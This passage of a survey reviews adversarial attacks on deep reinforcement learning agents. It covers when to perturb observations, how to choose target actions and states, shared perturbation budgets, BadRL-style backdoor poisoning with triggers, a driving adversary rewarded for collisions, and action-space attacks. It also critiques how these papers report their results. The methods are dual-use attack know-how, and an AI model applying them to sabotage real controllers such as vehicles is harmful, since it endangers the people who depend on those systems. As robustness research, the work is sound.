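Solving this exactly is impractical. An episode of 500 steps has $2^{500}$ possible schedules, which is more than $10^{150}$. Even if the attacker strikes at exactly five steps, there are about 255 billion. Each schedule also needs its own perturbations, which the attacker can't compute in advance because an attack at step 10 changes the victim's actions and therefore what it observes from step 11 onwards.

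The paper therefore splits the problem in two. A rule that needs little computation decides when to attack, and an existing method then computes a perturbation for that step alone. Most such rules compare some output of the victim with a threshold, so they don't enforce the cap Γ directly. The number of attacked steps depends on how often the output crosses the threshold, so an attacker who wants a particular attack rate has to find the threshold by trial and error.

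### Fixed intervals and high values

The simplest schedule attacks every $N$th step, regardless of what is happening in the game. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tried this on a Pong agent trained with A3C, using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.001. Attacking every tenth frame did little harm. But computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Reuse cuts computation by 90%, but the attack rate is still 100% because every frame is perturbed. "Every tenth frame" can therefore describe how often an attacker computes a perturbation or how often it attacks, and only the attack rate measures temporal sparsity.

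Kos and Song also tried a rule based on the victim's value estimate $V(o_t)$, a prediction of future reward that A3C learns alongside the policy. The attacker perturbs a frame only if the value computed from the clean frame is above 1.4, on the theory that the best time to disrupt a victim is when it is close to scoring. This rule did much more damage than the every-tenth-frame schedule. The two perturbed nearly the same number of frames per episode, about 120 and 125 respectively, so the extra damage must come from the timing.

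This is good evidence that timing matters, though it comes from only one game and one training algorithm. The number 1.4 has no meaning for other victims, since values depend on the discount factor and the size of the rewards. A high value also predicts only high future reward, and doesn't show that the victim's next action matters. Once the victim has hit a winning shot in Pong, the value is high, but nothing it does with the paddle can lose that point.

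### Confident moments

Other rules look at how strongly the victim prefers one action. The strategically timed attack, from *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses the gap between the most and least preferred actions:

$$c(o_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid o_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid o_t), \qquad b_t = 1 \ \text{ if } \ c(o_t) \ge \beta.$$

The gap between the highest and lowest action probabilities is 0.86 for (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and 0.05 for (0.36, 0.33, 0.31). For a DQN victim, the attacker first converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. The premise is that a well-trained victim strongly prefers one action when the others would greatly reduce its reward, and has nearly equal preferences when the choice hardly matters. In the paper's Pong example, an attack at step 84 changes "up" to "down" and the victim misses the ball. An attack at step 25, when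 the ball is far away, does not affect the score.

Whenever the gap reaches β, the attacker uses the Carlini-Wagner search to make the victim take its least preferred action, and stops the search once the perturbation's L-infinity size is below 0.007. The experiments used victims trained with DQN and A3C on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. DQN victims were more vulnerable than A3C victims in most of the games, but not in Pong.

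The 25% figure is a somewhat optimistic estimate for the attacker. It averages the lowest attack rates that matched the full attack's effect, which the experimenters found by running each attack with many values of β. An attacker who had to choose β before the game might need to attack more often.

Qu and colleagues, whose search for single pixels appeared above, measure confidence by normalised entropy instead:

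$$\zeta_t = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i, \qquad b_t = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \zeta_t < \zeta^*,$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the probabilities of the $m$ actions. The entropy is 0 if one action has all the probability and 1 if all actions are equally likely. In Pong it drops when the ball is near the paddle, much as the preference gap rises.

Their most striking result is from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Changing one pixel in an average of six frames cut the DQN victim's return from 224 to 13.7. The average game had 535 frames, so the attack rate was about 1%. For the victim trained with PPO, a large drop in return required attacking 27 frames. With four pixels changed per attacked frame, the returns of the PPO, A2C and ACKTR victims in Breakout fell to zero at any threshold above 0.3.

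The same threshold can produce very different attack rates for different victims. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN victim's return hardly changed until the threshold was close to 1. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which lets few of a DQN victim's frames qualify for attack. If two actions have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, the softmax gives the better one a probability of only 0.52, so the measured uncertainty is high even though a DQN victim always takes that action.

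### Does confidence mark a critical moment?

If the attacker forces action $a$ in state $s$ for one step and then leaves the victim alone, the expected loss is $Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)$, where $a^*$ is the action the victim would have taken and $Q$ is the true value of each action under the victim's policy. The preference gap and the entropy are proxies for this difference and can be poor ones.

An agent that learns action probabilities directly may give almost all the probability to an action that is only slightly better, because training keeps making the better action more likely. For DQN, the gap depends on the scale of the rewards. Q-values of (2.0, 1.9, 1.0) give a gap of 0.28 at the usual softmax temperature of 1. Multiplying every reward by ten would change the Q-values to (20, 19, 10) and the gap to 0.73, but the best way to play would stay the same.

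Duplicate actions can also change the gap and the entropy without changing the victim's behaviour. For example, a Pong victim might move up with probability 0.96. If it puts 0.95 on "up" and 0.01 on each of the other five actions, including "up with the fire button", its gap is 0.94 and its normalised entropy is 0.16. If it splits the 0.96 evenly between the two "up" actions, the gap falls to 0.47 and the entropy rises to 0.50. The paddle moves the same way in both cases, but an attacker whose threshold lies between the two gaps, or between the two entropies, would attack in only one.

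*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear counterexample. Its victim was an A3C agent trained to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, by choosing from a small set of steering angles. The preference gap was large on a straight stretch of road, at steps 65 to 95, where a single wrong turn of the wheel isn't critical. The car was in more danger near the corner, at steps 105 to 135, where it is less stable. Sun and colleagues attribute the strong preference on the straight to the higher reward the victim collects there. The preference rule wasted attacks on these harmless moments and needed about 80 of the episode's 400 steps to do as much damage as their own method did by attacking at one.

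The premise holds better in Pong and Breakout, where Sun and colleagues found that the preference gap and their own damage estimate picked out similar moments. In these games, a few decisions matter a great deal and most don't matter at all, so the agent tends to be most confident when its decisions matter most. I expect the rule to be less reliable for an agent that earns reward continuously, as the car does.

 

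*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that attackers in several papers reverse the rule and attack only when the variance of the Q-values is low, because they care more about stealth than damage. It also criticises both kinds of rule for depending on thresholds set by hand.

### Predicting the damage

A wrong action often does harm only several steps later, and sometimes only if another wrong action follows. The critical point attack from Sun and colleagues takes this into account by simulating the future. At each step, the attacker does the following:

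1. Predict the state $s_{t+M}$ that the game will reach in $M$ steps if the victim plays normally.
2. For every possible sequence of $N$ forced actions, predict the state $s'_{t+M}$ that the game will reach if the victim takes those actions and then returns to normal play.
3. Compute the damage estimate $|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})|$, where $T$ measures how dangerous a state is.
4. If a sequence's estimate exceeds a threshold Δ, perturb the next $N$ observations to cause those actions. Otherwise wait one step and start again.

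The attacker must design $T$ for each task. In TORCS, $T$ is the car's distance from the centre of the road. In Pong and Breakout, it is the distance between paddle and ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball reaches the victim's edge of the screen. Sun and colleagues also tried using the predicted reward, which would have avoided this manual work, but the predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons.

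In Pong and Breakout, the attack needed two consecutive steps to make the paddle miss the ball, while one step was enough in TORCS. The TORCS attacker compared 200 steering angles and looked three steps ahead, because a car takes a moment to leave the road. Against an agent with continuous steering, the method predicted the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

Trying every sequence is feasible only for very short attacks, because with 200 steering angles even a two-step attack has 40,000 possible sequences. The attack is also sensitive to the threshold Δ. In Breakout it worked well for Δ between 23 and 43, but a lower threshold triggered weak attacks and a higher one made suitable moments hard to find. Because the damage estimate is an absolute difference, a forced action that steers a badly placed car back towards the centre also counts as damage.

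The antagonist attack replaces the hand-made danger measure with a second agent. At each step, the antagonist outputs a number $p_t$ and a target action. If $p_t$ is above 0.5, the attacker perturbs the observation to make the victim take the target action. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns when to attack and which action to target. It can attack at most $N$ times per episode, and this is one of the few methods that enforce the cap in the original timing problem.

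The antagonist needed three steps in Pong and Breakout, one more than the critical point attack. In simulated robot tasks, it needed one step for Hopper, two for Inverted Pendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah. A step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so five steps take about 20 milliseconds. In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode ends early if the hopper, the walker or the pendulum falls, and the victim earns no more reward. HalfCheetah has no such rule, which may be why it took the most steps.

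Attacking at so few steps requires training beforehand. The critical point attack needs a model of the game, which Sun and colleagues trained on about 20 million frames. For Atari, this model predicted the console's memory rather than the picture on the screen. The antagonist needs to practise against the victim, for 8 million frames in the robot tasks. The preference rule needs only the victim's current outputs. Sun and colleagues do not report the sizes of their perturbations, so their results show that an attacker can succeed in very few steps, but not how much it must change at each one.

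### Steps out of how many?

The counts in these papers refer to different stretches of play.

| Timing rule | Victim and task | Attacked steps | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value (Kos and Song) | A3C, Pong | 120 | whole game |
| Low entropy (Qu and colleagues) | DQN, Breakout | 6 | whole game |
| Preference gap, as tested by Sun and colleagues | A3C, Pong | 6 | about 67 steps |
| Preference gap, as tested by Sun and colleagues | A3C, Breakout | 5 | about 111 steps |
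| Critical point (Sun and colleagues) | A3C, Pong and Breakout | 2 | one rally or life |
| Critical point (Sun and colleagues) | A3C, TORCS | 1 | episode of about 400 steps |

Sun and colleagues report that the preference rule needed six steps in Pong, or 9.0% of the total, and five in Breakout, or 4.5%. These figures imply totals of about 67 and 111 steps. A whole game of Pong is far longer than 67 steps. Kos and Song attacked once every ten frames and made 125 attacks per episode, which implies about 1,250 frames. Sun and colleagues' totals must therefore cover something like one rally in Pong or one life in Breakout, and they do describe the antagonist's three steps as falling within "one life cycle".

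The critical point attack takes two steps per rally or life, so attacking a whole game takes more. Making the victim lose 21 rallies takes 42 attacked steps. Breakout gives the player five lives, so ending the game would take about ten steps, compared with six frames for Qu and colleagues' much simpler entropy rule. The "two steps" and "six frames" figures therefore can't be compared directly. The whole-game totals don't show that the entropy rule is better either, because the victims differ, and the rule needed 27 frames against Qu and colleagues' PPO victim.

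The improvement over the preference rule also depends on which baseline is used. In their introduction, Sun and colleagues compare the one or two steps their critical point attack needs with the 25% of steps in the original paper. In their own tests on Pong and Breakout, however, the preference rule needed only five or six steps, so their attack reduced the count by a factor of two and a half to three. The gain was much larger in TORCS, where the count fell from about 80 steps to one.

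Attacks also change the length of the game. Qu and colleagues found that the total number of frames fell as they attacked more of them, especially in Breakout, where each missed ball costs a life. If a clean game lasts 2,000 steps and an attacker ends it at step 200 by attacking ten times, the attack rate is 5% of the steps played but 0.5% of the steps in a clean game. Qu and colleagues calculate their 1% figure by dividing by an average of 535 frames, but they don't specify whether that average comes from clean or attacked games. In Pong, attacks can lengthen the game, since a victim that would have won 21–0 plays more points if an attack makes the match close.

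With frame stacking, each frame stays in the stack for four steps, so an attacker who changed the screen itself at every tenth step would alter 40% of the observations.

The number of attacked steps per episode, given with the average lengths of clean and attacked episodes, would remove most of this confusion.

### One budget for several steps

A cap on the number of attacked steps counts a faint perturbation the same as a huge one. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the attacker divide a total amount of perturbation among several steps. The attacks change the victim's actions, such as an engine's thrust, rather than its observations. Dividing a budget this way could also work for observations, which the paper suggests as future work.

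Their myopic attack has a separate limit $b$ at every step. Their look-ahead attack has one limit $B$ for a window of $H$ steps:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \|\delta_k\|_2 \le B.$$

The attacker simulates the window in a copy of the environment and uses gradients to find the desired perturbation at each step. If the lengths of these perturbations add up to more than $B$, it subtracts λ from each length and sets any negative result to zero, choosing λ so that the remaining lengths add up to $B$. For example, with desired lengths of (3, 1, 0.5, 2, 0.5) and $B = 3$, λ is 1 and the attacker uses (2, 0, 0, 1, 0). It attacks only two of the five steps, even though the method doesn't explicitly limit the number of steps.

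An L1 budget across time steps tends to concentrate the attack on a few steps, just as an L1 budget across pixels tends to concentrate it on a few pixels. An L2 limit across the window would shrink all five perturbations by the same factor and skip none. Lee and colleagues tried both limits. After each step, the attacker plans again with the remaining budget and window, because the real game may have diverged from the simulated one.

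They compared the attacks on several tasks, including Lunar Lander, in which an agent trained with PPO has to land a spacecraft. To make the budgets equal, they gave the myopic attack $b = B/H$ at every step. With $B = 3$ and a window of five steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the victim's return. With $B = 5$, the myopic attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack did severe damage. Spreading the same $B$ over ten steps generally weakened the attacks, and the advantage of looking ahead shrank at high budgets, where both attacks already did about as much harm as they could.

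In one episode, the attack prolonged the flight. The lander touched down, took off again and hovered until time ran out, burning fuel. The budget refills at the end of each window, so in a 500-step episode with five-step windows the attacker can use $B$ a hundred times. A shared budget of this kind limits the attack's intensity over any short period, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker strikes only a few times per episode.

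### Agents with memory

Some recent work studies attacks on agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. Like other agents with memory, they keep an internal state, so the effects of a perturbation can outlast the attack. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues tested four such agents, all variants of the Dreamer algorithm, under several attack schedules. The periodic attacks perturb frame $t$ when $t \bmod n = 0$, with $n$ equal to 2, 4 or 6. Other schedules cover only the first or second half of the episode.

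The table below shows results on four simulated control tasks for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four on average. Each score is the area under the curve of return against the L-infinity budget, from 0 to 0.12, scaled so that a perfect return at every budget would score 1. The third column gives the average score across five gradient-based attacks that target different parts of the agent, such as its action probabilities or value estimate.

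| Frames attacked | Attack rate | Score under attack | Score under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| First half | 50% | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Second half | 50% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Three of these schedules have the same attack rate but different effects, so the rate alone doesn't determine the damage. Attacking the first half harmed the victim more than attacking the second. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that early perturbations corrupt the agent's internal state before it has settled, and the errors persist. That is plausible, but an agent without memory could show the same pattern. A walking robot that falls early has to get up again after the attack stops, and an early mistake can reduce reward over more of the episode. Running the same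 schedules on a memoryless agent would help separate the two explanations.

When they perturbed one frame in four, the attacks had little more effect than random noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean observations correct the internal state if they arrive often enough. *CIVA* (2026), another attack on world-model agents, lists "recurrent dilution" among its challenges. Its attacker perturbs every frame from a starting step to the end of the episode, rather than selected moments.

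Attacking 25% of frames achieves almost nothing here, although the strategically timed attack did full damage at the same rate. The attack here strikes periodically rather than at chosen moments, and Kos and Song's fixed schedule was also weak. The tasks differ as well, since the Dreamer agent's pole-balancing task doesn't involve lives. *ARB4WM* includes no schedule that waits for critical moments, so its results don't show that world-model agents resist well-timed attacks.

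The word "temporal" in a paper's title doesn't always refer to sparsity. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) use it for perturbations that depend on earlier ones. They want to strengthen the correlation between successive perturbations, not to attack fewer steps.

### Sparse poisoning during training

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with some training steps to make the agent respond to a trigger, a particular pattern in its observation. The agent plays normally until the trigger appears, then takes an action the attacker chose. Such an attack has two attack rates, one for training and one for use.

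*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues) limits the number of poisoned steps to $\epsilon T$, where $T$ is the number of training steps and $\epsilon$ is a share of steps, not a perturbation size. At a poisoned step, the attacker adds the trigger to the observation and changes the reward. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also overrides the agent's action. After training, the attacker can only add the trigger.

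To choose its moments, the attacker estimates how much a state is worth attacking:

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^\dagger),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $Q^*$ gives its Q-values and $a^\dagger$ is the action that the trigger should cause. This measures lost reward directly instead of inferring it from the victim's confidence. The attacker estimates $Q^*$ in a simulator, and attacks only if $V_A(s)$ is in the top $k$ per cent of the values it has seen so far among the states it targets. Because the rule depends on rank, multiplying all the rewards by ten wouldn't change which states it selects. *TooBadRL* (2025) goes further and optimises the timing of the trigger together with the inputs it changes and the values it gives them.

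Cui and colleagues poisoned only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps. In a training run of ten million steps, 0.003% would be 300 steps. The attack rate in use was much higher:

| Game | Training steps poisoned | Test observations with trigger | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 4.69% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 0.47% | 85% |
| Qbert | 0.002% | 0.99% | 76% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 4.90% | 76% |

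In all four games, the victim took the chosen action every time the trigger appeared, but the loss of return varied. The test-time figures are the ones to compare with other methods' attack rates, and they are roughly 150 to 2,500 times the training figures. At 0.47%, the Breakout attack is sparser than Qu and colleagues' 1%, but they attacked an agent that nobody had tampered with.

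## Attacks aimed at a chosen action or state

Cui and colleagues' trigger makes a tampered agent take one fixed action. An attacker who wants a particular action from an untampered agent needs a new perturbation for each observation, and also has to work out which action would do the most harm.

### Success at a single decision

Let $z_a(o)$ be the victim's score for action $a$, either a Q-value or a probability, and let $a^*$ be the action with the highest score on the clean observation $o$. An untargeted attack succeeds if any other action overtakes $a^*$:

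$$\max_{a \neq a^*} z_a(o+\delta) > z_{a^*}(o+\delta).$$

A targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen action $t$ overtakes all the others:

$$z_t(o+\delta) > \max_{a \neq t} z_a(o+\delta).$$

If $t$ isn't $a^*$, any perturbation that meets the second condition also meets the first, so a targeted attack needs at least as large a perturbation as an untargeted one. If the victim samples its actions from a probability distribution, the attacker can only make the target more likely.

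The table below uses invented numbers for a moment in Pong when the ball is about to pass above the paddle. The Q-values are the true values, assuming the victim plays on without further attacks.

| Action | True Q-value | Loss if taken | Probability, no attack | Probability, untargeted attack | Probability, "down" targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Up with fire | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
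| Stay | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Down | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The untargeted attack replaces "up" with "up with fire", which counts as a success but causes the victim no loss. It cuts the probability of "up" by 0.50, but the probability of "down" also falls. If the victim samples its action from these probabilities, the untargeted attack lowers its expected loss at this step from 0.095 to 0.033. The targeted attack reduces the probability of "up" by less but raises the expected loss to 0.705.

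Changing only whether the agent fires isn't always harmless. Qiaoben and colleagues describe a moment in a shooting game when the best action is to stay and shoot, and the worst is to stay without shooting, which can get the agent killed. The similarity between two actions is therefore a poor guide to how much harm switching from one to the other will do.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* raised this objection to Huang and colleagues' method in 2017. It defines an attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action $a_w$, the one with the lowest Q-value, more likely. The attacker minimises $-\log \pi(a_w \mid o+\delta)$ by computing one gradient, trying many random step lengths along it, and keeping the step that leads the agent to choose the lowest-valued action. This attack did more damage than Huang and colleagues' method on two simple control tasks, balancing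 a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a hill.

In the pole-balancing task, however, the gain must come from the search, probably from trying many step lengths. The choice of target can't explain it, because the task has only two actions and lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other.

### Choosing the target

The strategically timed attack uses the simplest target, the victim's least preferred action. For a DQN victim, this is the action with the lowest Q-value. For a victim that learns action probabilities directly, it is the least likely action. That may not be the worst action, because the victim gains little from ranking two bad actions correctly once training has made both rare.

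Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, train a second agent to choose the target. Their method, PA-AD, has two parts. At each step, a "director" observes the true state and names a target action. An "actor" then computes the perturbation that gives this action the largest possible lead over the others within the budget. Only the director learns, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. The actor just takes one gradient step. (If the victim chooses at random, the director names a direction in which to shift all the probabilities.)

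This division makes the learning problem much smaller. An Atari director chooses among at most 18 actions, whereas an attacker that learns to output the perturbation directly must choose 28,224 numbers. With the same amount of training, such a direct attacker barely affected most of the Atari victims. Sun, Zheng and colleagues also prove that an optimal director paired with a perfect actor gives the strongest attack possible within the budget, though in practice neither part is perfect.

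The table shows the DQN victims' average returns over 1,000 episodes. The L-infinity budget ranges from 0.0002 to 0.001 across games, but is the same for every attack on a given game.

| Game | No attack | Untargeted | Lowest Q-value as target | Learned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 88 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
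| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 88 | 0 |

Targeting the action with the lowest Q-value did less damage than the untargeted attack in six of the seven games, even though it used ten gradient steps and the untargeted attack used one. One plausible explanation is that the action with the lowest Q-value is not the most harmful one. Another is that the perturbation budgets are too small to make the victim choose that action, in which case it often takes its usual action.

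The target-action rate, the share of attacked steps at which the victim takes the target action, would help to separate the two. A low rate would suggest that the budget is too small, and a high rate with little damage would suggest that the targets are wrong. The rate needs a baseline, because if a victim already moves up 40% of the time, an attacker who always targets "up" would get a rate of 40% even if the perturbations had no effect. The rate also doesn't measure harm. Cui and colleagues' trigger always produced its target action, but the damage varied between games.

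The learned target did the most damage in every game, but its lead is partly due to a weak baseline. A stronger untargeted attack, with ten steps and momentum, reduced the Seaquest return to 2,337, almost the same as under the learned attack. The director also needs 5 million frames of training against a victim that trained for only 6 million.

### When the victim's values mislead

Targeting the lowest Q-value makes sense only if the victim's Q-values are close to optimal, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* notes that nobody has proved this for neural networks in general. The assumption is doubtful because a well-trained agent seldom takes terrible actions and so has little experience of what follows them. A successful attack then pushes the agent into unfamiliar states, where its estimates may be even worse.

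In Qiaoben and colleagues' tests, an attack guided by the victim's value estimates was weaker than an untargeted attack on all four simulated robot tasks. In Ant, the victim's return was 5,071 under the value-guided attack and 1,648 under the untargeted one. In HalfCheetah, the value-guided attack did no more damage than random noise. These victims trained with PPO, which uses value estimates to guide training but not to choose actions.

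The value-guided attack did better against DQN victims, which choose actions directly from their Q-values. With ten gradient steps, it beat an untargeted attack in three of four Atari games, though each figure averages only five episodes. The premise seems to hold better when the agent's behaviour depends on the values, but the losses in Sun, Zheng and colleagues' table also come from DQN victims, so this dependence can't fully explain the results.

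The Robust Sarsa attack from Zhang and colleagues trains a separate Q-function for the victim's policy to get better value estimates. An extra loss term keeps these estimates stable under small changes, which made the attack stronger in most of their settings. In Qiaoben and colleagues' tests, Robust Sarsa reduced the Ant return to 413, but in Hopper it was weaker than the attack using the victim's own values.

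Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, found that agents trained on perturbed observations to resist attacks estimate the values of actions they would not choose less accurately than ordinary agents do. A robustly trained agent may therefore survive a lowest-Q-value attack partly because the action it ranks lowest is not actually the worst one. If so, testing it with that attack alone would make it look safer than it is.

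Even perfect Q-values can mislead an attacker who plans to attack more than once, because they measure the return the victim would get if it were not attacked again. Suppose that going left at a junction leads to a choice between rewards of 10 and −10, and going right leads to a choice between 8 and 6. Without further attacks, the victim would get 10 on the left and 8 on the right, so "right" has the lower Q-value. An attacker who always forces the action with the lowest Q-value pushes the victim right, then attacks again to reduce its reward to 6. A better attacker lets the victim go left and attacks only at the second choice, which reduces the reward to −10.

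Sun, Zheng and colleagues use an example with the same structure to prove that worst-action attacks can be suboptimal. Their director can avoid this problem because it learns from the whole game.

### A driving attacker that wants collisions

An attacker that minimises the victim's reward may cause only trivial harm. A driving agent's reward usually includes speed or comfort as well as safety, so an attacker can reduce it by slowing the car. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives its "strategic targeted adversary" a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

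The victim drives a simulated car through a left turn across oncoming traffic. It observes its own speed and heading and the relative positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, and chooses an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². The adversary picks a target acceleration $a^{adv}$ from the same range. It then takes 50 gradient steps to minimise

$$\big(a^{adv} - \pi(o+\delta)\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

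With continuous actions like these, the victim's action almost never matches the target exactly, so a target-action rate would need a tolerance. The average gap between the chosen and target accelerations is a simpler measure.

The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. The first three victims trained with standard algorithms. The fourth is an earlier agent designed to resist attacks, and the last is Fan and colleagues' agent, which trained against an adversary of this kind.

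| Victim | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 58.7 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| SAC | 0 | 0.6 | 64.6 | 93.5 |
| TD3 | 22.3 | 34.4 | 45.3 | 76.5 |
| DARRL | 1.5 | 2.5 | 42.8 | 31.8 |
| IGCARL | 0 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 12.8 |

The attack is effective against ordinary agents. TD3 crashed in most runs at the largest budget, even though small perturbations in a separate test changed its acceleration less than any other baseline's. At ε = 0.03, about half of TD3's runs ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn, so counting every failed turn as a success for the attacker would have roughly doubled the apparent success rate.

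The two robust agents crashed less often with a perturbation budget of 0.05 than with one of 0.03. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so if the agents were the same in both tests, the attack at 0.05 was not the strongest available. Fan and colleagues argue that the adversary is dangerous because it plans over several steps, but they don't compare its collision rate with that of an adversary that plans only one step ahead, so their results show that the attack works but not how much the planning contributes.

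### Luring an agent to a chosen state

The enchanting attack, from *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tries to bring the victim from its current state $s_t$ to a chosen state $s_g$ in $H$ steps. Before the game, the attacker trains a video prediction model, which takes the current picture and a sequence of actions and predicts the picture that will follow. During the game, the attacker repeats four steps:

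1. Sample 2,000 action sequences and use the model to predict where each one leads.
2. Keep the 400 sequences whose predicted pictures are closest to the target, adjust the sampling probabilities to favour actions like theirs, and sample again. After the last round, choose the sequence that ends closest to the target.
3. Use the Carlini-Wagner search to find a perturbation that makes the victim take the first action of this sequence.
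4. Observe the new state and plan again from there.

The repeated sampling is necessary because six actions over 40 steps give about $10^{31}$ possible sequences. Replanning keeps a single failure from ruining the attack. If each perturbation worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, a fixed plan of 40 actions would run without an error only 13% of the time. The prediction model needs no information about the victim, but the search for perturbations uses the victim's network.

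The experiments used DQN and A3C victims on five Atari games. To create a target, the experimenters saved the game at some point, played $H$ random actions, and recorded the state they reached. They then restored the saved game and tried to lure the victim to that state. They used ten starting points, spread evenly over an average episode, and horizons from 1 to 120 steps. If they used each starting point once, every success rate is based on only ten trials.

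For horizons under 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert, three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random. The paper attributes this to the model's less accurate predictions in these games, which lead the attacker to plan for a future that doesn't happen. The success measure may add to the problem because it compares whole pictures. An attack could bring the victim to the right place and still count as a failure because the enemies were somewhere else.

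Random targets avoid the bias of picking easy ones by hand, and some sequence of actions has reached each of them at least once. But they are not dangerous states, and many are probably close to the start because random moves tend to cancel out. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent for a short time, but not that it can lead the agent into a disaster.

### How close counts as arriving?

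Success by horizon is the share of $n$ trials in which the victim ends within a tolerance τ of its target:

$$S(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[D\big(s^{(i)}_{t+H}, s^{(i)}_g\big) \le \tau\Big],$$

where $D$ is the distance between two states, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result depends heavily on τ. The enchanting attack's experimenters used the L2 distance between pictures, divided by a constant "given by the image resolution", with a tolerance of 1. They specify neither the constant nor the brightness scale used for this distance.

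For 84 by 84 pixel greyscale images, the constant could reasonably be 84 or 7,056, and brightness could run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. The last column shows how many pixels could flip between black and white without exceeding the tolerance.

| Brightness scale | Distance divided by | Pixels that can flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 84 | all 7,056 |
| 0 to 1 | 7,056 | all 7,056 |
| 0 to 255 | 84 | none |
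| 0 to 255 | 7,056 | 765 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, any two pictures would match and every attack would succeed. The failures in Seaquest and Chopper Command rule out this scale, at least for pictures of this size. Of the remaining two conventions, the looser one would tolerate 765 flipped pixels. Pong's paddles and ball cover only a few dozen pixels, so this convention would accept them almost anywhere on the screen. The stricter one would reject a picture in which a white ball had moved by one pixel on a black background.

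A baseline without the attack would show whether the tolerance τ is too loose. If an unattacked victim ended up within τ of the target in 60% of trials, a success rate of 75% under attack would be a gain of only 15 percentage points. The paper reports no such baseline. It would also help to measure distance by the positions of the relevant objects, such as the paddle and ball, and to report success at several tolerances.

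### Changing the action itself

An attacker can also alter the victim's actions before they reach the motors, without changing its observations. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) tests this on simulated robots that navigate to a goal. The attacker learns to add a perturbation to each action so that the robot goes to a different goal. It is rewarded for bringing the robot closer to the new goal and penalised whenever the robot reaches the original one. Training the attacker doesn't require the victim's weights, but it does require a working copy of the victim and the environment.

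An attacker who changes the victim's actions directly doesn't have to find an input that makes the network choose the target action, which is the hard part of an observation attack. But the victim still observes its true position and can correct its course at the next step. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues argue that this makes targeted attacks on actions harder than attacks on observations, though they don't test the two side by side.

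One attacker receives the robot's observations and actions, and another receives only the actions. Both also receive the distance to the attacker's goal. The table shows how many times the robot reached each goal in a 1,000-step episode when the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart. A new pair of goals appeared each time the robot reached one.

| Robot | Attacker's information | Attacker's goals reached | Original goals reached |
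|---|---|---|---|
| Point (simple robot) | Observations and actions | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Point (simple robot) | Actions only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car (two driven wheels) | Observations and actions | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Car (two driven wheels) | Actions only | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The paper calls these figures success rates, but they are counts, so 11.1 doesn't mean 11.1%. With the better attacker, about 93% of the goals the simple robot reached were the attacker's, compared with 54% for the car. The attacker did better with less information, perhaps because the extra inputs made learning harder. Four of the five attackers that saw only the simple robot's actions learned to earn high rewards, compared with two of the five that also saw its observations.

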